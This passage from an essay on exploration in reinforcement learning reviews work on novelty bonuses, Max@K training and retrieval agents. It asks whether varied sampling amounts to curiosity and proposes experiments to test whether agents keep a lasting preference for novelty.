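A model can also become more varied because variety helps with the task. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* discusses training that scores a group of answers by the best one. Suppose a problem can be solved only by algebra or only by geometry, with equal probability, and the model can't tell which. If it always uses algebra, it has a 50 per cent chance of success, however many attempts it makes. If it picks a method at random for each attempt, its chance of success is still 50 per cent with one attempt but rises to 75 per cent with two. Training on the best of two therefore favours the random choice, even though the formula has no novelty term.

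*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a bonus for what an agent found rather than how it wrote. A language model answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The main agent earned 1 for a correct answer. A second agent could also earn 0.1, whether or not its answer was correct, by retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved.

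Each agent had 64 attempts at each of 100 two-step questions:

| Agent | Questions solved at least once | Gained over the untrained model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 77 | – | – |
| Trained without the bonus, 1,000 steps | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Trained with the bonus, 700 steps | 78 | 4 | 3 |

The bonus didn't appear necessary, since the agent without it solved more questions. But the run with the bonus stopped at step 700 of 1,000 because of a memory conflict on a shared computer, and the agent without the bonus had also solved only 78 questions at step 850. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the bonus does harm, and Zhai and colleagues call it indicative rather than definitive. They also note that the untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per question, which left little for a variety bonus to add.

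### Is varied sampling curiosity?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* argues that most work of this kind misuses the word "curiosity". After training, a language model is a fixed function from text to probabilities for the next word. Raising its randomness, taking many samples or searching a tree of partial answers changes how a program uses that function, but not the function itself. Bonuses such as Dai and colleagues' measure the novelty of the model's own output, so they don't reward the model for finding out how anything else behaves.

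The paper calls an agent "curious" only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions during the task, chooses actions because they are likely to improve the predictions, and keeps the improvement after its current context is gone. An agent that saves reflections on its failures may act better next time, but saving them isn't enough to make it curious, because it isn't choosing actions to improve its predictions.

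An obvious reply is that language models learn from the text they are reading. A model that has seen ten results from an unfamiliar machine may predict the eleventh quite well, even though its weights haven't changed. The paper accepts that this could satisfy the first two conditions, but not the other two. The third is the important one for what an agent pursues. The fourth seems too strict, because an agent that tests every switch on a machine to see what it does is investigating, even if it forgets the results when the conversation ends.

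The paper also proposes a behavioural test of the third condition. Among actions that are about equally good for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and it should lose that preference when the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal. The test identifies agents whose behaviour currently depends on the signal. If an agent acquired the preference in training, the preference should remain after the signal is removed.

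### A test for a lasting taste

None of these experiments tests that prediction. The closest is Pathak and colleagues' run on Level 3 without further training, but in that run moving right looked the same as seeking out what the agent hadn't seen. The experiments also don't check whether an agent trained on empowerment still prefers to keep its options open after the reward stops.

A suitable test would train agents with memory in buildings that change every episode. One group would train on a task plus a novelty bonus. A second would train on the task alone, and a third would get bonuses of the same size at random moments, to show whether any extra reward has the same effect. The researchers would then remove the bonuses, stop training the agents and put them in new buildings. They would need to shuffle the colours and positions of the doors, so that a habit such as turning right couldn't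 be mistaken for an interest in new rooms.

The agents must also know that exploring won't help them. Suppose a goal worth 1 is in plain view ten steps away, and looking into an unseen room on the way would take four extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, going straight there is worth 0.60 and making the detour is worth 0.49. The possible results of training would then lead to different behaviour:

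| What training left behind | Goal not yet found | Goal in view |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of turning right | Turns right | Turns right |
| Exploration as a means | Explores | Goes straight to the goal |
| A taste for novelty | Explores | Looks into the unseen room |

The researchers could vary the length of the detour to measure how much task reward an agent will give up to see something new. They could also give the agent a false memory of having already seen the room, much as Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave their agents a false map of visits. An agent that pursues novelty should then stop taking the detour.

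Other choices would test for a preference for options or control. To separate a preference for options from one for novelty, an agent could choose between a familiar hall with ten exits and an unseen room that locks behind it. To test for a preference for control, it could choose between a lever that works a familiar lamp and one connected to nothing. If the agents were then trained further on the task reward alone, any preference that reduced that reward should eventually disappear. It would be useful to know whether it lasted longer than a habit that reduced the reward equally, such as touching a particular wall.

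The same design would work for a language model that uses tools. Researchers could give the model a question, a confirmed answer and a folder of irrelevant files, with a small penalty for each file it opens. If a model trained with a novelty bonus kept opening files and the same model trained without the bonus did not, the first would have acquired something like a preference for looking. Current bonuses are unlikely to produce this preference because they compare separate answers that the model never sees together. A bonus for opening files that the model hasn't yet opened in the same session would be more likely to, since the model could see what it had already read. Researchers could also test whether an assistant trained to leave real decisions to programmers would leave them to people who ask it to plan a trip.
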